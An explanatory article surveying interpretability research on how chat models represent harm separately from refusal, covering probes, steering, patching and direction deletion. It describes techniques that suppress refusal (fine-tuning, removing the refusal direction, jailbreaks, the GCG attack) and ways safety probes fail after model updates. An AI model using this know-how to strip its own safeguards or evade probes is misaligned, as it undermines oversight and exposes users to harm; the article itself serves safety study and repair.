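# What lowering refusal probability does to a language model's internal recognition of harm

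## What are refusal probability and harm recognition?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages and to refuse some requests. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack, the model will usually reply with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Refusal probability is the probability the model assigns to starting its reply with a phrase like this. Harm recognition means only that the numbers the model computes internally, before it replies, differ between harmful and harmless requests.

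Researchers can lower a model's refusal probability by training it further or by editing its internal values. The altered model then answers requests it used to decline, but its answers alone don't show whether it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

### From next tokens to refusal probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

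The probability of a whole phrase is therefore a product. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives "I" a probability of 0.70 as the first token, then gives "'m" 0.60 and "sorry" 0.90. The opening "I'm sorry" has probability 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.378. If "cannot" has probability 0.30 after "I", then "I cannot" has 0.21. Let a bare "Sorry" have 0.12. The three openings add up to a refusal probability of about 0.71. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define the quantity in the same way:

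P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every phrase y in a fixed list of refusals,

where x is the request and each P(y | x) is a product of token probabilities like the ones above.

If the probability of "I" falls to 0.10 and that of "Sorry" to 0.01, and nothing else changes, refusal probability drops to 0.09. The calculation does not include whether the request was harmful.

Refusal probability shows changes that a count of refusals can miss. Lu and colleagues tracked it while they gave a small model safety training. For an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, it rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases. A model rarely picks an option with a 10% probability, so its replies would probably have looked normal.

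The sum favours short phrases because a longer phrase's probability is the product of more numbers below 1, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out. That paper instead takes the best-scoring phrase and divides its log-probability by its length in tokens. Some researchers look only at the first token. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adds up the probabilities of tokens such as "Sorry" and "I" and compares the total with that of all other tokens. The shortcut works because refusals often begin with "I", whereas replies to harmless requests start in more varied ways. In *SDialog* (2025), the most likely first token of such replies, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. But the shortcut also counts helpful replies that begin with "I", such as "I can help with that". In the example above, it would give 0.82 instead of 0.71.

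A reply can also withhold help without any stock phrase, so a list of opening phrases would miss it. The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to label a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but left out the core of what the user wanted.

### Layers, the residual stream and directions

The logits come out of a stack of layers. Each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token itself and passes through every layer in turn. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. A layer takes in the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

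x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The term a_ℓ comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and m_ℓ comes from a small network (the MLP) that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its values at a given layer the model's activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits.

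*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

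The wording of a refusal appears late in this stack. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined a 28-layer Qwen model by converting its residual stream into token rankings after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. In all 17 refusals of harmful requests, "sorry" first became the top-ranked token at layer 22 or 23. This result locates the word but doesn't establish which layers determine whether the model refuses.

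The usual working assumption is that a concept, such as harm, corresponds to a direction in the space of those thousands of numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classic example from word vectors. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step can serve as a direction for gender. One vector has a position along many directions at once, thousands of them according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

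For harmfulness, the simplest recipe is to average the activations over many harmful requests, average them over many harmless ones, and subtract:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Once d is scaled to length 1, a new request's score is the dot product d · x, which measures how far the request's activation x lies along d. A harmfulness direction gives harmful and harmless requests different scores, whether or not the model refuses them. It may differ from the refusal direction, whose removal from the residual stream lowers the probability of refusal.

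Models don't represent every concept as a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The word analogies also proved fragile, since one set of word vectors got 75% right on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the claim that all features are directions is almost certainly false, but that directions approximate some features well. Researchers therefore need to establish a harmfulness direction for the particular model, layer and set of requests they are studying.

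### The three stages of a refusal

In experiments on fine-tuned models, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divided refusal into three stages. First, the model recognises the request as harmful and turns that recognition into an internal signal to refuse. Then it opens its reply with words of refusal. Last, it completes the refusal without producing harmful content. They made the opening a separate stage because earlier work had shown that changing the first words tends to change the rest of the reply.

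Refusal probability measures only how a reply begins, and a reply that begins as a refusal can still go on to supply harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning and grouped 110 harmful requests by the refusal probability at the start of the reply. For 22 of the 32 requests with a probability between 0.9 and 1.0, the reply began as a refusal and then supplied harmful content. The same happened for 52 of the 68 requests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

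Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, use another three-part scheme, taken from earlier work, that follows refusal through the model's layers instead of through the reply: harm detection, build-up along the refusal direction, and expression in the late layers. They studied a case in which refusals had almost vanished and found that the model still computed the refusal, but the late layers did not express it. Many of the replies in that case were incoherent, so a fall in refusals does not necessarily mean a rise in useful compliance.

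A model's text doesn't directly show whether it recognizes harm. Readers have to infer this from whether it refuses or complies, and neither is reliable evidence. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones when both were rewritten in look-alike characters, so its refusals were no evidence that it could tell the two apart. A model that complies with every request may have lost the distinction, or may still make it internally without any effect on its responses.

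### Four things that can happen to the harm signal

A toy example shows what may happen to the harm signal when refusal probability falls. Before the change, harmful requests score 4 on average along the harmfulness direction and harmless ones score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Later layers trigger a refusal whenever the score passes 2.

- **Intact but disconnected.** The scores are the same as before, but passing 2 no longer triggers anything.
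- **Shifted or rotated.** The two groups are as far apart as ever, but in a different place. Perhaps every score has dropped by 3, or the line between the groups has turned by 60 degrees. Later layers that still apply the old cutoff along the old direction now miss many harmful requests.
- **Weakened.** The groups have moved closer together, say to an average gap of 1, and they overlap.
- **Erased.** The groups coincide, and no way of reading the activations separates them.

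The table gives two numbers for each case, assuming the scores are normally distributed. One is the share of harmful requests that still pass the old cutoff. The other is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one along the direction that now best separates the two groups.

| Harm signal | Harmful requests past the old cutoff | Harmful outscores harmless, best direction |
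|---|---|---|
| Intact but disconnected | 98% | 99.8% |
| Shifted down by 3 | 16% | 99.8% |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 50% | 99.8% |
| Weakened to a gap of 1 | 16% | 76% |
| Erased | 2% | 50% (guessing) |

Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from a model's activations. A probe that keeps its old cutoff can't distinguish a signal that has shifted from one that has weakened. Researchers can distinguish them only by searching again for the best direction in the activations, so their results depend heavily on how they build their probes.

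Bypass means that a harm representation survives but does not lead to refusal. In the pure case, the signal is intact but disconnected. A shifted or rotated signal also survives, but later layers may fail to pick it up. Rotation alone need not do damage, since later layers can rotate with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions that carry moral content in OLMo-3 by about 40 degrees, yet a probe trained on that content was 100% accurate before and after. That fine-tuning was part of making the chat model, and moral content is broader than harm, so the case shows only that a large rotation can leave information fully readable.

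*LEACE* (2023) defines a concept as erased, relative to a family of classifiers, when none of them predicts it better than a constant guess. For linear classifiers, this happens exactly when the groups being classified have the same average activation. A more flexible classifier could still tell the groups apart by, for example, how their activations spread out, so the strength of an erasure claim depends on which classifiers failed.

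Real changes can mix these outcomes, and a signal may be intact at one layer but faint at a later one. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) draws the same contrast for unanswerable questions. It distinguishes an encoding failure, in which the model lacks the information that it should abstain, from a routing failure, in which the model has that information but it does not affect its behaviour. The paper's evidence favoured a routing failure.

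### Why the difference matters for repair

If the signal survives, a repair can leave it alone and mend the way later layers respond to it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do this with models that had lost some of their refusal behaviour after fine-tuning on medicine, law or finance. They write the original model's refusal direction r back into the weights, so that a layer's output h becomes

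h′ = h + βr, with β = α · rᵀΠh

The matrix Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the subspace most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength, so harmful requests should get a strong push toward refusal and harmless ones hardly any. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, the push without Π cut the success rate of an automated attack called GCG from 31% to 4%. That model still refused plain harmful requests, so the test mainly measures resistance to attack rather than the ability to restore lost refusal. With Π, refusals of harmless requests barely changed.

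The method depends on harmful requests still producing distinctive activations. If that difference were erased, β would be about the same for harmful and harmless requests, and the push would make the model refuse everything or nothing. *HARC* (2026) rests on a similar premise. It trains a model to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful requests, on the grounds that attacks tend to suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction stays active in either the prompt or the reply.

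If a model has lost its internal signal for harm, the developer has to teach it to recognize harm again through new safety training. Experiments by Lu and colleagues give an idea of the drawbacks. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals as the target replies. The two larger models then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejection rates also rose above 20% for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process".

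## How can one tell whether harm recognition has survived?

Researchers compare the altered model with the original. They use probes to find out what information the activations contain. In interventions, they change the activations and observe the replies to learn how the model uses that information. They can also ask the altered model whether a request is harmful. These methods can disagree, and a probe may score highly for reasons that have little to do with harm.

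### Frozen and refitted probes

A linear probe gives a request with activation x the score

s(x) = w · x + b

and labels the request harmful if the score reaches a threshold. The weights w and the offset b come from training on requests with known labels. Only movement along w changes the score, so the activations can move a long way in other directions without affecting it.

A frozen probe keeps the weights w and bias b fitted on the original model. If it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in the altered model, the signal it detects is still there, in roughly the same place. If it fails, the signal may have disappeared or moved.

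A frozen probe still works well after moderate rotation. In the earlier toy example, harmful and harmless requests lay 4 standard deviations apart. Rotating the line between them by an angle θ leaves a gap of 4 cos θ along the old direction. At 30 degrees, the gap is 3.5 and the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.99. At 60 degrees, the AUROC is 0.92, and it doesn't fall to chance until 90 degrees.

Real models behave similarly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, which had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

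A refitted probe learns a new w and b from the altered model's activations. If it succeeds where the frozen probe failed, a linear classifier can still separate the two sets of requests, though perhaps using a different cue. If both probes fail, the linear information is gone or too weak to learn from the available examples.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions against treating the refitted probe's loss as lost information and the frozen probe's extra loss as rotation. It tracked both kinds of probe, reading a property unrelated to harm, while a model learned coding by reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. The gap shows that the old probe had become a worse fit for the later model, but not how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

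### AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests at 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 and three harmless ones at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the threshold is 1.5. It classifies all six correctly, and AUROC is 1 because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

Subtracting 2 from every score preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 1, but all six scores are now below the threshold of 1.5. The probe labels everything harmless, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would bring accuracy back to 100%.

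Accuracy would also fall to 50% if only the harmful requests' scores dropped, each by 1.5. The two groups would then overlap, and no threshold would classify more than four of the six requests correctly.

| Change | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Accuracy at 1.5 | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| All scores down by 2 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.8, −1.4, −1.0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
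| Harmful scores down by 1.5 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.67 | 50% | 67% |

Shifts of this kind are common when developers update a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. In the worst case, updating Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

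Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Someone who saw only the detection rate might conclude that the newer model had lost half its ability to recognise harm.

The threshold is part of the probe, and the model's later layers don't use it when they respond to the activations. A shift that makes the probe's threshold fail therefore doesn't prove that the model's route to refusal fails for the same reason, though it makes that explanation worth testing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for chat models whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning. AUROC held up much better than accuracy at the old threshold.

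### What a probe may read instead of harm

Harmful test requests tend to contain words that ordinary requests don't. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs, without using a language model. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

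A model's activations carry information about the words in the prompt, so a probe can learn to identify harmful requests from their wording alone. Such a probe would keep working after almost any alteration to the model, because a model has to encode the words of a request to answer it. The probe's score would then show only that the model still encodes those words.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how far probes depend on such cues. Its probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but did badly on other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of malicious questions was 99.5% accurate on its held-out test prompts, but flagged only 29% of the malicious requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections.

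They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe still classified 79% of the cleaned AdvBench requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned requests, the probe correctly classified 96% of them as harmless, so it had been responding largely to the style of the instructions. The probes also responded to alarming words, giving false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them.

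The collapse on new datasets may be less severe than it looks. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious requests, so accuracy on them is the share that passes a fixed threshold. A shift in scores between datasets would lower that share even if malicious requests still ranked above harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite an earlier study by Fomin that measured ranking. In that study, AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on a dataset left out of training, which is serious but far from a collapse, and the shortcuts that the study could identify did not cause the gap. The result on the cleaned requests is harder to dismiss, since most of them were classified as malicious with nothing harmful left in them.

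Checkpoints saved during training provide another test, because a model near the start of training has learned almost nothing about harm. Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the beginning of training to the finished chat model. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected their exploratory report under a rule against AI-written text. At each checkpoint, they computed the average difference in layer 15 activations between harmful requests in seven categories and ordinary instructions, and used it as a probe.

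AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the weights are still close to random, probably because even random weights turn different words into different vectors. When an AI model rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. AUROC on the rewritten prompts then rose unevenly over training and ended high, as one would expect if the model gradually learned something beyond the words.

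Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern within finished models. Probes on the first layer, which has done little more than encode the tokens, were 94% to 98% accurate on the familiar datasets.

Some probes detect more than vocabulary. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set that pairs safe and unsafe prompts containing the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. On XSTest, the probes outperformed the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other benchmarks, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

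### Deleting a direction does not delete the information

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model needs it, researchers often delete the probe's direction and see whether behaviour changes. With ŵ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

If performance drops after a deletion, researchers conclude that the model needed the deleted information. If performance doesn't change, they conclude that the model didn't need it. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. Jiang (2026) tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe on the altered activations. Probe accuracy stayed at 100% in one model and went from 98.7% to 98.8% in another. In 58 of 60 runs, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value after one direction was deleted.

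For example, suppose the activation stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe can no longer recover y, but a refitted one can recover it from the second copy. Although the activation still contains y, the model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second.

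Jiang's experiments tested state tracking in small models, not recognition of harm. The models, with at most 410 million parameters in the main tests, had to track properties such as whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones or how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested. The same logic still applies to refusal. If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, its refusals depended on that direction, but other directions may still carry information about harm.

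A stronger test removes directions until no linear probe works. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier, removes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats on what is left. The paper used it to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the method had blocked linear classifiers without removing all the information.

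Removing dozens of directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang compared each deletion with the removal of a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the full set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the small models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of equal size eliminated at most 4%. Deleting a single probe direction had made the information look unused, because it reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks.

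The bracket task shows why that comparison matters. The probe still performed above chance after the procedure had removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size reduced the models' performance by 31% to 64%. The results were clearer at 32 dimensions, at least for the transformer, which lost 83% of its performance, compared with 4% for a random subspace.

The test can also show that a model doesn't need the information. In one run, a newly trained probe did no better than chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

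Sometimes a single deletion is enough. Deleting the direction between the two groups' average activations makes those averages equal, which is the condition for linear erasure in *LEACE*. In the example above, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and deleting the diagonal between them leaves both averages at (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such deletion blocked linear classification of gender about as well as many rounds of the iterative method. The extra effects of further rounds came from shrinking the space.

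Researchers often compute refusal directions as a difference between averages too, so removing one can erase more linear information than removing a probe's direction, at least at the layer and token position where they computed it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that scores can still help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when both groups have the same average. Suppose four harmful requests score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four harmless ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, so a standard linear probe trained on these scores learns a weight of zero. But a harmful request outscores a harmless one in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. Anyone claiming that harm recognition has been erased should therefore specify the measure they used as well as the classifiers.

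### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations, x′ = x + αd, to test how the replies change. If adding the harmfulness direction makes an altered model refuse harmless requests, its later layers can still turn that signal into a refusal. This doesn't show that the model produces the signal itself when given a harmful request, which has to be tested with a probe.

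Maruyama and Pace steered the finished OLMo chat model with directions from different checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 32% of an even mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding directions from later checkpoints raised refusals, in some cases to nearly every question, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. Refusal therefore seems to have causes other than the signal along these directions.

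Directions from the earliest checkpoints separated the two sets of prompts with high AUROC, but using them produced incoherent text or failed to control refusals even after rescaling.

Successful steering can also mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed a model's output through a normally dormant pathway, making it look as if the intended feature had changed.

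Activation patching uses activations that a model actually produced. In their fine-tuning study, Lee and colleagues ran the original and altered models on identical tokens. At one layer, they overwrote the altered model's entire vector with the original's, for the prompt and again at every token of the reply. When they repeated this at different depths, refusals returned abruptly at a particular layer rather than gradually with depth.

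The result shows that the altered model's remaining layers can still produce a refusal from the original model's state. But it doesn't show that the harm signal was missing before the patch. The copied vector contains everything the original model had computed by that point, possibly including the decision to refuse. At the last layer the test is trivial, because the altered model only has to convert the vector into logits.

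Copying in the other direction, from the altered model to the original, is more informative about recognition. If an early state from the altered model still makes the original model refuse, the harm signal has survived in a form that the original's later layers can use.

Patching tests whether a layer's activations are sufficient to produce an answer, while deleting a direction tests whether that direction is necessary. In one of Jiang's models, copying the activations at a late layer restored 97.5% of the logit difference between a clean and a corrupted input, even though deleting any single direction there did not impair performance.

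### Asking the model

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to classify each request. Gemma, Llama and Qwen answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, where their probes had done badly. A probe's failure on new data is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise harm.

But asking a model to classify a message changes its activations, and can make harmful and harmless messages easier to separate even when the request doesn't mention harm. David and Fomin added a classification instruction after the user's text and placed a probe at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. In two of their three models, asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well as asking whether the input was malicious or benign.

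A correct answer shows that the altered model can work out that a request is harmful when asked, but it may not do so while answering the request. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the alteration may have changed how the model answers questions in general. The reply-inversion test reduces part of this problem by wording the question so that recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers.

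### What a sound study needs

Test prompts must be new to the probe. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) trained a probe on plain-text requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests. The AUROC of 0.985 suggested intact recognition, but it was partly due to the probe having been trained on those requests in plain text. The paper then split the prompts in half 200 times, training a probe on one half and testing it on encoded versions of the other. It also tested each probe on encoded versions of its own training half, to separate the effect of memorisation from that of a smaller training set. Lee and colleagues scored their frozen probe on the same prompts in both models. Some results exceeded the original model's score on held-out prompts, and memorisation could explain this.

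The harmful and harmless prompts should also resemble each other. *ObserverBench* (2026) abandoned a safety test because a word-based classifier solved it as well as a probe did. Its replacement kept the requested action the same and varied whether the user was authorised. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses matched requests about the same material, such as one about deploying malware and another about analysing it after an attack. Researchers should run a text-only classifier on the same prompts. They should also keep whole datasets out of training, because prompts from one source often share a style.

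Further comparisons show how much of a score has anything to do with refusal or harm:

- A base model shows what comes from general training. In the study by Lee and colleagues, probes on three base models reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, close to the 0.946 to 0.976 of their chat versions. Most of the separation therefore predates safety training, and its survival doesn't show that the effects of safety training survived.
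- Unrelated directions show how much any training moves the activations. In Tsatsos's reasoning models, the safety direction had rotated by about as much as 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety.
- Random labels show what a probe can achieve by accident. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the safe and unsafe labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, but at later checkpoints single runs could land far above or below it, so one shuffle isn't enough.

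A study should report AUROC, accuracy at the old threshold, and accuracy at a new threshold set on separate prompts. Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate using only harmless prompts, but this did not return the detection rate to its earlier level.

Interventions need their own checks. Refitting a probe after a deletion tests whether the information is gone, and deleting a random subspace of the same size shows how much damage any deletion would do. The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. Jiang found that a common way of reading activations from one type of model returns the vector from one block too early. That vector differed from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

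As a control for patching, Lee and colleagues copied in the original model's state from a harmless prompt. Refusals stayed near zero, so not just any state from the original model triggers them. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it was coherent, and scored harmful content separately. The two measures gave conflicting results for 9,653 of 91,090 replies. Of those, 92% contained no recognisable refusal, yet a safety classifier rated them safe.

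## Does an aligned model store harmfulness apart from refusal?

Chat models appear to have one signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it, and the first helps produce the second. If a single signal served both purposes, removing refusal would also remove the model's recognition of harm.

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so on typical requests, a direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless also separates refusals from answers. To test whether the model stores harmfulness separately from refusal, researchers study exceptions, such as harmless requests that it refuses, or change its activations and observe the replies. The experiments in this section start from ordinary chat models or earlier checkpoints of the same models, not models trained to stop refusing.

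### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn. The last token of the request therefore comes before the last token of the whole prompt, and the model can draw on the entire request at both positions.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at these two positions in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the closing tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

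They used plain requests, without jailbreaks, and began with the two typical groups: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The average activation of each group served as its centre. They then took the exceptions and asked which centre each was closer to. One of their measures is a difference between two cosine similarities:

s(h) = cos(h, c_refused harmful) − cos(h, c_accepted harmless)

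Here h is the activation for a request and each c is a group's centre. A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
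| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

A model's activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, but by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. When a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request may still be grouped with those for other harmless requests.

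The researchers also tried the tokens just before the end of the request and all the template tokens after it, but only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model. A probe at the end of the prompt, where many studies place theirs, may therefore partly detect that the model is about to refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own interpretation. The activations at the end of the prompt may still group by harmfulness, but with the model misjudging the exceptions. It would then accept a harmful request because, by that point, it represents the request as harmless. The grouping alone can't rule this out.

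Jailbreak prompts produced a similar mismatch. The model's activations at the end of the prompt lay on the acceptance side, but for some types of jailbreak, its activations at the end of the request still lay well on the harmful side. Zhao and colleagues concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's internal representation of how harmful the request is. They then used the signal at the end of the request to build Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests, and tested whether that signal survives fine-tuning.

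### Steering and the reply-inversion test

To test what each signal does, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them. We would expect this if perceived harm leads to refusal, but it doesn't show that the directions do different things, because a second refusal direction would have had the same effect.

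The reply-inversion test separates the two explanations. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Normally, harm leads to words of refusal. In this test it leads to a word of agreement, so a direction that raises perceived harm should push the answer one way and a direction that promotes words of refusal should push it the other way. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

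| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer the way a change in perceived harm would. When the researchers added the refusal direction, the answer about the cake stayed "No", which they took as a sign that this direction didn't change the model's judgment.

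jamies, a commenter on LessWrong, questioned what "refusal" means here. The "refusal rate" that the researchers plotted for this test seemed to be the share of "No" answers. But "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the direction has failed to make the model refuse, which would undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

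The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They said "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, making the model produce words that mean refusal in the given context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that if the question hadn't asked for "Certainly" or "No", some replies would have ignored the question and declined, while others would have said something like "No".

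The bomb example supports their account. If the answer reflected only the model's judgment, adding the refusal direction would have made the model classify making a bomb as harmless. A general push toward words like "No" is a simpler explanation for both rows.

But the same push toward "No" makes the cake example weaker evidence, because it could hide any small increase in perceived harm caused by the refusal direction. The test does show that the refusal and harmfulness directions are different, because adding the harmfulness direction would have changed the cake answer to "Certainly".

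The result for the harmfulness direction has only partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on newer models and found that adding the harm direction flipped 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version, which gave every steering vector the same length and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's judgments and pushed its answers toward "safe".

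### When the two signals form

Recognition of harm and refusal also arise largely at different stages of training. The base models that Lee and colleagues studied already separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as their chat versions did. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a chat model.

Reblitz-Richardson tracked a "moral subspace" through OLMo-3's training checkpoints. The subspace is made up of three directions, each computed from a different dataset as the difference between average activations on morally loaded text and on neutral text. The datasets cover everyday actions, fables and ethical judgments.

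After 1,000 training steps, the moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their fully trained versions. This rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining, though a checkpoint near the end will resemble the final one anyway. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the directions by 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757, and it stayed there through later training.

For refusal, the study computed the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last prompt token, before and after post-training. The difference in the base model is the "precursor" of the refusal direction. The cosine between the precursor and the refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is still above chance, since random directions with the same spread as the activations had a cosine below 0.070 in 95% of cases. Noise can't explain the low value, because directions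 computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form without drifting toward the later refusal direction. Its cosine with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

The paper compares 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.757 is a fairer comparison because it and 0.155 both compare the model before and after post-training. That gap is still large, though part of it may come from the token position. A base model has had little or no training on the chat template, so its activations at a template token may mean little, whereas the moral directions came from ordinary text, which the base model was trained on extensively.

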